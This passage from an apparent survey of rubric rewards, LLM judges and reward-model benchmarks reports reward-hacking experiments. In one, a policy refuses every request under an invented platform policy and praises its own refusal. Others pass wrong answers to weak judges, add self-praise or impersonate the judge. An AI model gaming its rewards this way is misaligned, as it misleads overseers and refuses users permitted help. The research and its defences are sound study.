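| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
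| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' when the model could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than just giving the judge the reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the knowledge in the reference answer, which someone still has to supply. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics only partly makes up for not having that knowledge. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.1% to 32.7% for those from five other models.

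Two of the published rubrics show what can go wrong. In a chemistry example, the reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Six of the seven criteria go beyond that answer, and one requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers carried over from the question. In a medical example, an essential criterion requires the exact bicarbonate dose that the reference answer recommends. If that dose were wrong, the rubric would penalize every correct response.

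### Checklists for everyday requests

Medical questions suit rubrics because experts largely agree on what an answer must contain. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to 130,000 ordinary requests from WildChat, with no human labels or expert answers:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer a request, which gives responses of varying quality.
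2. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lists the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
3. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, writes two new responses. The large model scores both on each question from 0 to 100, and the team averages 25 such scores. If code can settle a question, such as whether a certain word appears, the team also runs a program and averages its result with the judge's.
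4. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one. The team keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion and trains the policy with DPO.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The team therefore added to every checklist a criterion that requires a direct answer in a suitable tone.

They also used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist to isolate the effect of the checklists. Two other baselines took their preference labels from reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. The first three benchmarks below test whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness.

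| Source of preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

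Using the judge without checklists lowered all five scores, while adding checklists raised all five. The comparison with reward models is less one-sided than the title suggests. Checklists were better for explicit instructions, but the Skywork model was slightly better on Arena-Hard and clearly better on AlpacaEval. A checklist captures what a user asked for, but people may also prefer an answer for qualities that nobody would think to request.

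In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation. Without a checklist, the judge gave both a correct translation and a garbled mix of languages a score of 100. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. The program check gave both 100, so code is not always the more reliable grader. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained a model that had not already been instruction-tuned, leaving out the program checks raised its FollowBench score from 51.7 to 55.3.

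Grading took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Deriving criteria from preferences

One way to find qualities that users don't mention is to look at which responses people preferred. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. The criteria are either hard rules that the prompt states explicitly, such as a word limit, or principles that describe more general qualities, such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone.

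To filter the rubrics, the team has the same language model judge the responses again, this time with the rubric but without the label, and discards the rubric if the verdict is wrong. For prompts with more than two ranked responses, the team keeps a rubric if the model judges at least half of the pairs correctly with it (at least three of the six pairs for four responses). The team then keeps only the correctly judged pairs.

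This filter removes rubrics that contradict the labels, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones helped. If the judge would have picked the right response without a rubric, almost any rubric will pass, and others will pass by luck. Many of the labels also came from models or programs, although Liu and colleagues describe them as human preferences. GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses, programs checked one of the instruction-following datasets, and two reward models ranked the science and medical responses. Some rubrics therefore explain a reward model's rankings, including any bias towards length or style.

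The team used the filtered data to train two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and one to compare two responses using that rubric. Together they averaged 70.1 on ten tests, against 57.7 for the same procedure without the training and 61.7 for the best 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Most of the lead over RM-R1 came from five tests of explicit instructions, where it was between 9.5 and 19.8 points. On human choices from HelpSteer3, the lead was only 1.8 points.

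Results were more encouraging when OpenRubrics labels were used to train a policy, which scored 79.5 on IFEval and 41.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The starting policy and the training method, DPO, were the same as in the checklist study. The trained policy kept the advantage of checklists on explicit instructions and, on general requests, almost matched the policy trained with the Skywork reward model. Criteria drawn from preferences may have supplied some of what the checklists lacked, although the two projects also used different judges.

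Writing a rubric adds a step, but developers can store the rubric and reuse it for every response to the same prompt. On 100 test prompts, the two OpenRubrics models took a total of 131 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models, which reason at length about each pair of responses, took 171 to 260 seconds.

### Rubric rewards at AI companies

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train Kimi K2 in 2025. Moonshot used verifiable rewards for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. For creative writing, open-ended questions and other general requests, the model compared pairs of its own responses using several sets of rubrics. The core set covers clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. A second set, meant to prevent reward hacking, prohibits opening compliments such as "Good question!" and sentences that explain why the response is good. Moonshot's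 staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

A model that grades itself may fail to notice its own mistakes. Moonshot first used preference data to train Kimi K2 as a judge, then kept updating its judgement during reinforcement learning with responses to checkable tasks. The company expected that learning to recognize correct answers on these tasks would also improve the model's judgement on subjective ones.

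DeepSeek moved towards rubrics in stages. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged answers to open-ended questions by taking a vote among several of its own verdicts. Six votes raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6. For R1, DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. It now prepares training data with rubrics and has a generative reward model grade the responses. The policy serves as that reward model and is trained with reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer.

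DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives robust scores, but it published no comparison with a scalar reward model. DeepSeek used these rewards to train specialist models, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them.

Rubrics are also common in training for deep research, in which a model searches for sources and writes a long report. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses weighted criteria for each question, and a judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) grades criteria from 0 to 4 and makes the rubric score half of the total reward. Formatting and citations count for 20% each, and use of the search tool for 10%.

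### Missing criteria

A rubric can reward only what its author thought to include. In the warfarin example, an answer could meet all four criteria and also recommend 10 grams of acetaminophen a day, a dangerous overdose. It would still score a perfect 1.0 because no criterion covers the dose. A scalar reward model might score it lower, since preference labels can reflect errors that nobody listed in advance. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Gupta and colleagues that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions.

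Criteria can also have side effects. Kimi K2's rubrics discourage disclaimers and hedging and favour clear, single answers. Moonshot acknowledged that this may make the model sound too certain when a question is ambiguous.

Seeing real responses helps a rubric writer avoid omissions. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists that a model wrote using sample responses with checklists the same model wrote from the request alone. The policy trained with the response-based checklists scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 72.8 for the policy trained with the request-only checklists, but the two did equally well on InFoBench.

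### Arbitrary weights

No measurement supports weighting a pitfall at 0.9 and an optional criterion at 0.3. If all four criteria in the warfarin example had equal weights, both answers would score 0.75. If the pitfall's weight were below 0.3, the answer that tells the user to skip warfarin would score higher.

The exact weights may matter less over thousands of prompts. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics. The score fell to 34.9% when they used only the essential criteria, so including enough criteria mattered more than ranking them. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

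In implicit grading, the judge balances the criteria without numerical weights and gives a single overall rating. This method produced the best policies in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, but its ratings are harder to trace to particular criteria. A developer may therefore have to accept a weaker policy to get a reward that is easier to correct.

A weighted sum also lets a response make up for a serious failure by meeting several minor criteria. The OpenRubrics judge instead checks hard rules before principles. In one test, the prompt required a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges preferred a longer response for its detail, but the OpenRubrics judge rejected it for breaking the limit.

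### Graders that disagree

Even with fixed criteria, two judges can disagree about whether a response meets them, and the same judge can give different verdicts on different runs. Suppose a judge misreads each criterion in the warfarin example 10% of the time, independently. The standard deviation of an answer's score is then about 0.16, not much smaller than the gap of 0.21 between the two answers. Averaging 25 independent gradings would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03, but would not remove errors the judge makes consistently.

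Narrower criteria leave less room for interpretation. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs rubric writers to avoid vague words such as "good" and to give each criterion a clear pass or fail. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), when software can check a criterion, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a separate tool scores it.

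Rubrics also make weak judges more useful. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes compare physician-approved answers with deliberately altered versions. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most. Policies trained with different judges scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% without. Rubrics narrowed the range only slightly, so the choice of judge still mattered.

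### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric becomes less informative as the policy improves. Once every response in a GRPO group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects their advantages. The policy may also have developed faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

*DR Tulu* therefore trains with rubrics that change over time. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model examine the policy's responses alongside the current rubric and the goal of training. The model looks for flaws in the rubric that could explain bad behaviour, then recommends adding, changing or removing criteria. If the rubric rewards long-windedness, for example, the model might recommend a penalty for answers of more than three paragraphs unless the user asked for that length. One set of criteria stays fixed, which limits how far the revisions can move the reward from its original purpose.

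Revising the criteria makes progress harder to measure, because a reward of 0.8 under the new criteria may represent a better response than 0.9 under the old ones. Developers also have to keep reviewing the criteria, since a rubric that a model has rewritten many times may no longer describe what they wanted.

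## How policies exploit judges and rubrics

In experiments published in 2026, policies exploited judges and rubrics much as earlier policies had exploited scalar reward models. A judge that reasons in writing should be harder to fool than a scalar reward model, and a rubric that doesn't mention length should not reward padding. But a judge still makes mistakes, and developers usually keep it fixed while a policy trains against it for hundreds of steps.

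### What it takes to reinforce a flaw

Under GRPO, a flaw in the judge matters only if the policy generates a response that triggers it and the judge accepts that response. The policy can't learn to exploit a flaw it never triggers, and if the judge rejects such responses, training makes them rarer.

The strength of the effect depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the judge gives each of eight responses a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts a share q of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted response as:

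advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.54. A wrongly accepted response therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy earns few other rewards.

### Fluent wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward came from a frozen judge that saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed the solution without writing out its reasoning. The table shows five of the study's 12 combinations of policy and judge, with results on 200 unseen problems before training and after 150 steps.

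| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level during training in any combination. Most of the accepted errors looked like ordinary solutions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

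As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept the rest of the training the same. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason that policy had failed to improve. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under a judge may have had more to do with the short training run. But the judges do seem responsible for its losses, since it ended at 32% when rewarded for correct answers, compared with 25% and 2% under two of the judges.

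*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that judge their own answers. Over five rounds of training on GSM8K, the pass rate rose to about 90% while accuracy stayed flat. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong. In one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model started with 20.9% accuracy, so the gap could be at most 79.1 points, and it reached 73.5.

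### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Lyu and colleagues studied a cruder exploit, using judges that could see the correct answer. Some judges still accept certain short replies that contain no mathematics. The team took 14 such patterns and asked which one a policy would exploit first.

Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it

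Suppose one pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A second pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge.

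The base policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote such replies on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each pattern to the fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, then ran GRPO 36 times against seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the policy exploited a flaw. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2.

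Six further runs used two patterns each, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from acceptance or frequency alone. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. The team also repeated four of the earlier runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them.

All 12 affected runs used hard prompts, which the untrained policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to these prompts, compared with 61–67% on easy ones. GRPO therefore gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time does better than the average response on a hard prompt but worse than average on an easy one, so GRPO would tend to suppress it on easy prompts. The hard and easy prompts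 came from somewhat different sources, which could account for part of the difference.

Measuring exposure takes 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, so developers could do it routinely. But the measurement covers only patterns that someone has listed, and fluent arithmetic mistakes like those in Wang's experiments don't form an easily recognized pattern. It also predicts only the first exploit. Once most responses in each group use that exploit, a different pattern can take over if the judge accepts it even more often. The runs without added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how often these flaws would emerge naturally.

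### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether written reasoning protects a judge from exploitation on general requests. They used scores from 0 to 9 given by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, then trained three small policies against the judges with GRPO.

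Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. By the end of training, most policies had nearly perfect scores from their own judge and falling scores from the gold model. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak in the gold score. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. Rubrics written by the gold model didn't help either, although they raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold model from 87.8 to 89.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect).

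Reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem, since the gold model's scores for the policies rose along with the training scores. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had stopped answering prompts. Asked for an essay on self-improvement, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then marked the response as finished, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that prohibited exactly this request. All 100 responses they inspected used this strategy. The gold model kept scoring such responses highly even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

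The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge, GPT-4.1, and compares responses in pairs. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A rising gold score therefore does not prove that responses have improved, which is a problem for every experiment that uses a strong model in place of human judges.

The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold model's reasoning, which may be why exploits carried over. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, policies exploited them as they had the judges without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges without imitation, which may partly explain why judges that answered immediately usually produced better creative writing policies in their experiments.

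### Rubrics with a known flaw

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't easily tell which bias a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a judge with a known bias. The judge scored each response against a rubric, then added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions.

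The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The timing depended largely on whether good responses already tended to have the feature. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began after step 450 on both datasets. Certain words and blessings were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting them between steps 68 and 116. Rewarding good responses also reinforces features that tend to appear in them, even without the bonus. The team suspects that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the other two settings, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account.

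Exploitation also reduced real performance. Ordinary rubric training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. An automated agent that compared early responses with later ones detected the exploitation in all six runs and located its start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

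### Rubrics that a judge applies correctly

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated the two by having three stronger models grade the same responses, first with the rubric and then without it. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on medical and science questions.

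To measure the judge's mistakes, the team took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its training judge and calculated the share on which all three stronger models disagreed with that judge. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In the warfarin example, such a judge would give full credit to an answer that advises against ibuprofen but never mentions the bleeding risk.

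A better judge did not fix the rubric's omissions. In medicine, the three models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Language model judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the starting policy's shorter ones is fairly convincing.

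The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. In line with this weighting, training raised the share of the first kind of criterion that the policy satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Developers could add more criteria for what to avoid, but listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

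### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics less predictable by removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt were graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns no reward on steps where that criterion is removed, while a response that is better in most respects still scores well.

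An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on full science rubrics lost 21.5 points from its peak, as scored by a stronger judge. Removing half the criteria reduced the loss to 16.4 points. Late in training, this method improved scores by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine, and it needs no extra calls to the judge. However, it only slows the decline, and it hardly changed peak scores.

### Giving the judge an opponent's objections

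In debate training, a second player points out flaws before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. It works as follows:

1. A policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a short critique of the solution.
3. A smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
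4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without the critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as correlated with correctness as before, and the solver kept most of its gains.

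Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer check supplied the reward. Debate closed 45% of the gap to the answer check. The stability is more useful than this small gain of two points, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Debate also rewards the critic for fooling the judge. In early runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which could also cut off a useful explanation. They think that critics will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect. It often conceded early in training but rarely later, because conceding earned less reward.

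When the judge had no private reasoning and its verdicts were limited to 50 words, critics made up quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved. Debate also slowed training, since half of each batch went to the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower. Two simpler changes, showing the judge pairs of solutions and requiring numbered steps, did worse than the ordinary single-player method.

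A critic's value also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate, without any training, on programming and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

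### The judge's quality or the capability gap

One explanation for these failures is the capability gap between the policy and the judge. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, because the policy can then write errors that the judge cannot detect. The other explanation is that the failures depend on the judge's quality, whatever policy trains against it. Kenton and colleagues' test with a weakened judge fits both explanations, because weakening a judge lowers its quality and widens the gap.

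Wang's combinations were meant to separate the two. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge trained the smaller policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge trained the larger one. The 3-billion-parameter judge exceeded its policy by more in both size and measured skill, so under the gap explanation it should have resisted exploitation for at least as long. But its policy reached the chosen level of exploitation after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy. A second comparison was also evidence against the gap explanation.

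Before training, Wang also measured how well each judge separated correct from incorrect answers. Across the 12 combinations, better judges were exploited less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A judge's size predicted exploitation poorly across model families. After training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

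Twelve combinations are too few to rule out the gap explanation. The difference between the two explanations' correlations was not clearly above zero for either the speed or the depth of exploitation. The experiment used only two policies, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. That judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family, so it was not a clean test.

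Other results also suggest that exploitation depends more on the judge's quality than on the capability gap between policy and judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same growth in exploitation when they trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy fooled two much stronger models, so using a judge stronger than the policy is not enough to prevent exploitation. But none of these experiments used a policy far more capable than its judge, which is where the gap should matter most. A better test would use the same judge for policies ranging from much weaker to much stronger than it.

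A judge with higher average accuracy can still be easier to exploit. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on hard prompts, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the particular bad replies the policy wrote.

If the judge's quality is what matters, developers should choose judges by testing them on the policy's own mistakes, fix the flaws with the highest exposure and add the rubric's missing criteria. They can also let simple mechanical checks override the judge, as Wahi (2026) recommends in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* after an automated system improved its score by deleting the grading instructions. But fixing a single flaw may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern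 a policy had exploited, the policy switched to another only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

If the capability gap is what matters, a judge that works today will fail as policies improve. Developers would then have to upgrade the judge along with the policy, or use a method such as debate, in which the critic improves as the policy does. Debate has some appeal under either explanation because it also makes a fixed judge more accurate, but the judge must still be able to tell a real error from an invented one.

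## How reward models are tested and what the tests predict

Few developers have enough compute to train a policy against every reward model they might use. They usually compare reward models on a benchmark instead, which is a fixed set of prompts and responses in which the better response is already known. Running a benchmark takes little compute, but its score predicts a reward model's performance much better for some uses than for others.

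### Pairwise and best-of-N tests

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. The right answer is about 84°C, because the air pressure there is a little over half that at sea level. The responses and scores below are invented.

| Response | Correct | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| About 84°C, because the air pressure is lower | Yes | 1.2 |
| 100°C, the same as anywhere else | No | 0.4 |
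| About 93°C, with a long explanation and a list of altitudes | No | 1.5 |
| About 115°C, because the air is colder | No | −0.3 |

A pairwise test compares the correct response with one wrong response at a time. This reward model gets two of the three pairs right, or 67%, while guessing would get 50%. A best-of-N test gives credit only if the correct response scores higher than all the others, so the model gets no credit here, while guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

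A model that picks the correct response in each pair 80% of the time would do so in all three pairs 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real figure is usually somewhat higher because all three pairs share the same correct response. The best-of-N test is harder, and it also matches how developers select responses, where one overrated answer is enough to spoil the result.

### What each benchmark added

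Lambert and colleagues released the first major benchmark, RewardBench, in 2024. Its response pairs cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs match working code with a buggy version, and others test whether the reward model prefers a refusal only when refusing is appropriate. Leading models soon scored above 90%, and several teams built tests for weaknesses that RewardBench had missed.

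*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can distinguish substance from style. On its easy items, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and on its hard items the wrong response does. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 94.3% on RewardBench, gets 88.9% of the easy items right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

RewardBench also lacked choices from a wide range of real users. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) addressed this with PPE, a benchmark of 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses that includes votes from Chatbot Arena users.

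JudgeBench pairs responses to difficult test questions, so a judge can't rely on which response reads better. GPT-4o gets only 59.8% right, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini gets 86.2% at its highest effort setting. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which outputs a score without any written reasoning, gets 80.0%. It scores higher than o3-mini on knowledge (76.6% to 67.5%) but lower on programming (78.6% to 100%).

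*RewardBench 2* (2025) replaced pairwise comparisons with best-of-N selection and added harder categories. One tests whether a reward model can identify responses that follow precise instructions, and no earlier scalar reward model in the Skywork team's comparison scored above 45% on it. Another uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 20. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

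An experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored highest among the open reward models that Liu and colleagues, who built it, compared in 2025. The team trained it on the usual 26 million preference pairs plus some of the 14 million it had discarded, after reversing the labels on those. The table compares this version with INF-ORM, the earlier open model with the highest average score.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward-V2 (experimental), 8 billion |
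|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| PPE, human choices | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| PPE, known answers | 64.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 83.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 86.5 |

The two models are less than three points apart on RewardBench but 10 to 23 points apart on every other test. RewardBench no longer distinguishes well between strong reward models.

### When a higher score helps

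Liu and colleagues plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models against their averages on newer benchmarks. The two rose together at first, but as RewardBench scores went from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer benchmarks variously improved, got worse or stayed the same.

The mismatch can be large. In their tables, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench and averages 67.0 on the six other tests. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores only 85.2 on RewardBench but averages 68.6 on the others.

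Part of the reason may be that developers were copying one another. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Developers also select models using public benchmark scores as a proxy for quality, so the top-ranked models will tend to include some whose errors don't lower their scores on that benchmark.

Benchmarks are better at predicting the results of best-of-N selection. *RM-Bench* had reward models select among answers that Tulu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, gave to programming and mathematics problems. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores selected better answers. *RewardBench 2* also found that its scores predicted best-of-N results well. This is expected, since both the benchmarks and best-of-N selection involve ranking finished responses.

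For reinforcement learning, however, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between top reward models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with those models. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because when all the models in a comparison score within a few points of one another, small differences in training data or style can easily outweigh the differences in accuracy.

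*RewardBench 2* concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong results in RLHF. It advises developers to use the top-ranked model's recipe to train a reward model within their own setup, rather than simply download that model.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for responses the policy generates.

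Suppose a benchmark contains four answers written by other models to the same prompt. Reward model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Reward model B swaps the middle two answers, so it gets five pairs right, or 83%.

| True quality of benchmark answer | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy then generates four answers of its own, each with a probability of 25%. Reward model A still ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, while reward model B makes the same mistake as before. The last two columns show the policy's probabilities after one update.

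| True quality of policy's answer | Score from A | Score from B | Probability after training with A | Probability after training with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.53 | 3 | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1 | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 1.51 | 2 | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 24.9% | 16.5% |

This toy policy has one adjustable weight for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. A plain policy-gradient update of size 1 increases each weight by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The best answer's weight therefore rises by 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, with A and by 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375, with B. The average quality of the policy's answers starts at 2.5. After the update, it is almost unchanged with A but rises to 2.75 with B, the less accurate reward model.

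If π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and m is the average score, then for this policy:

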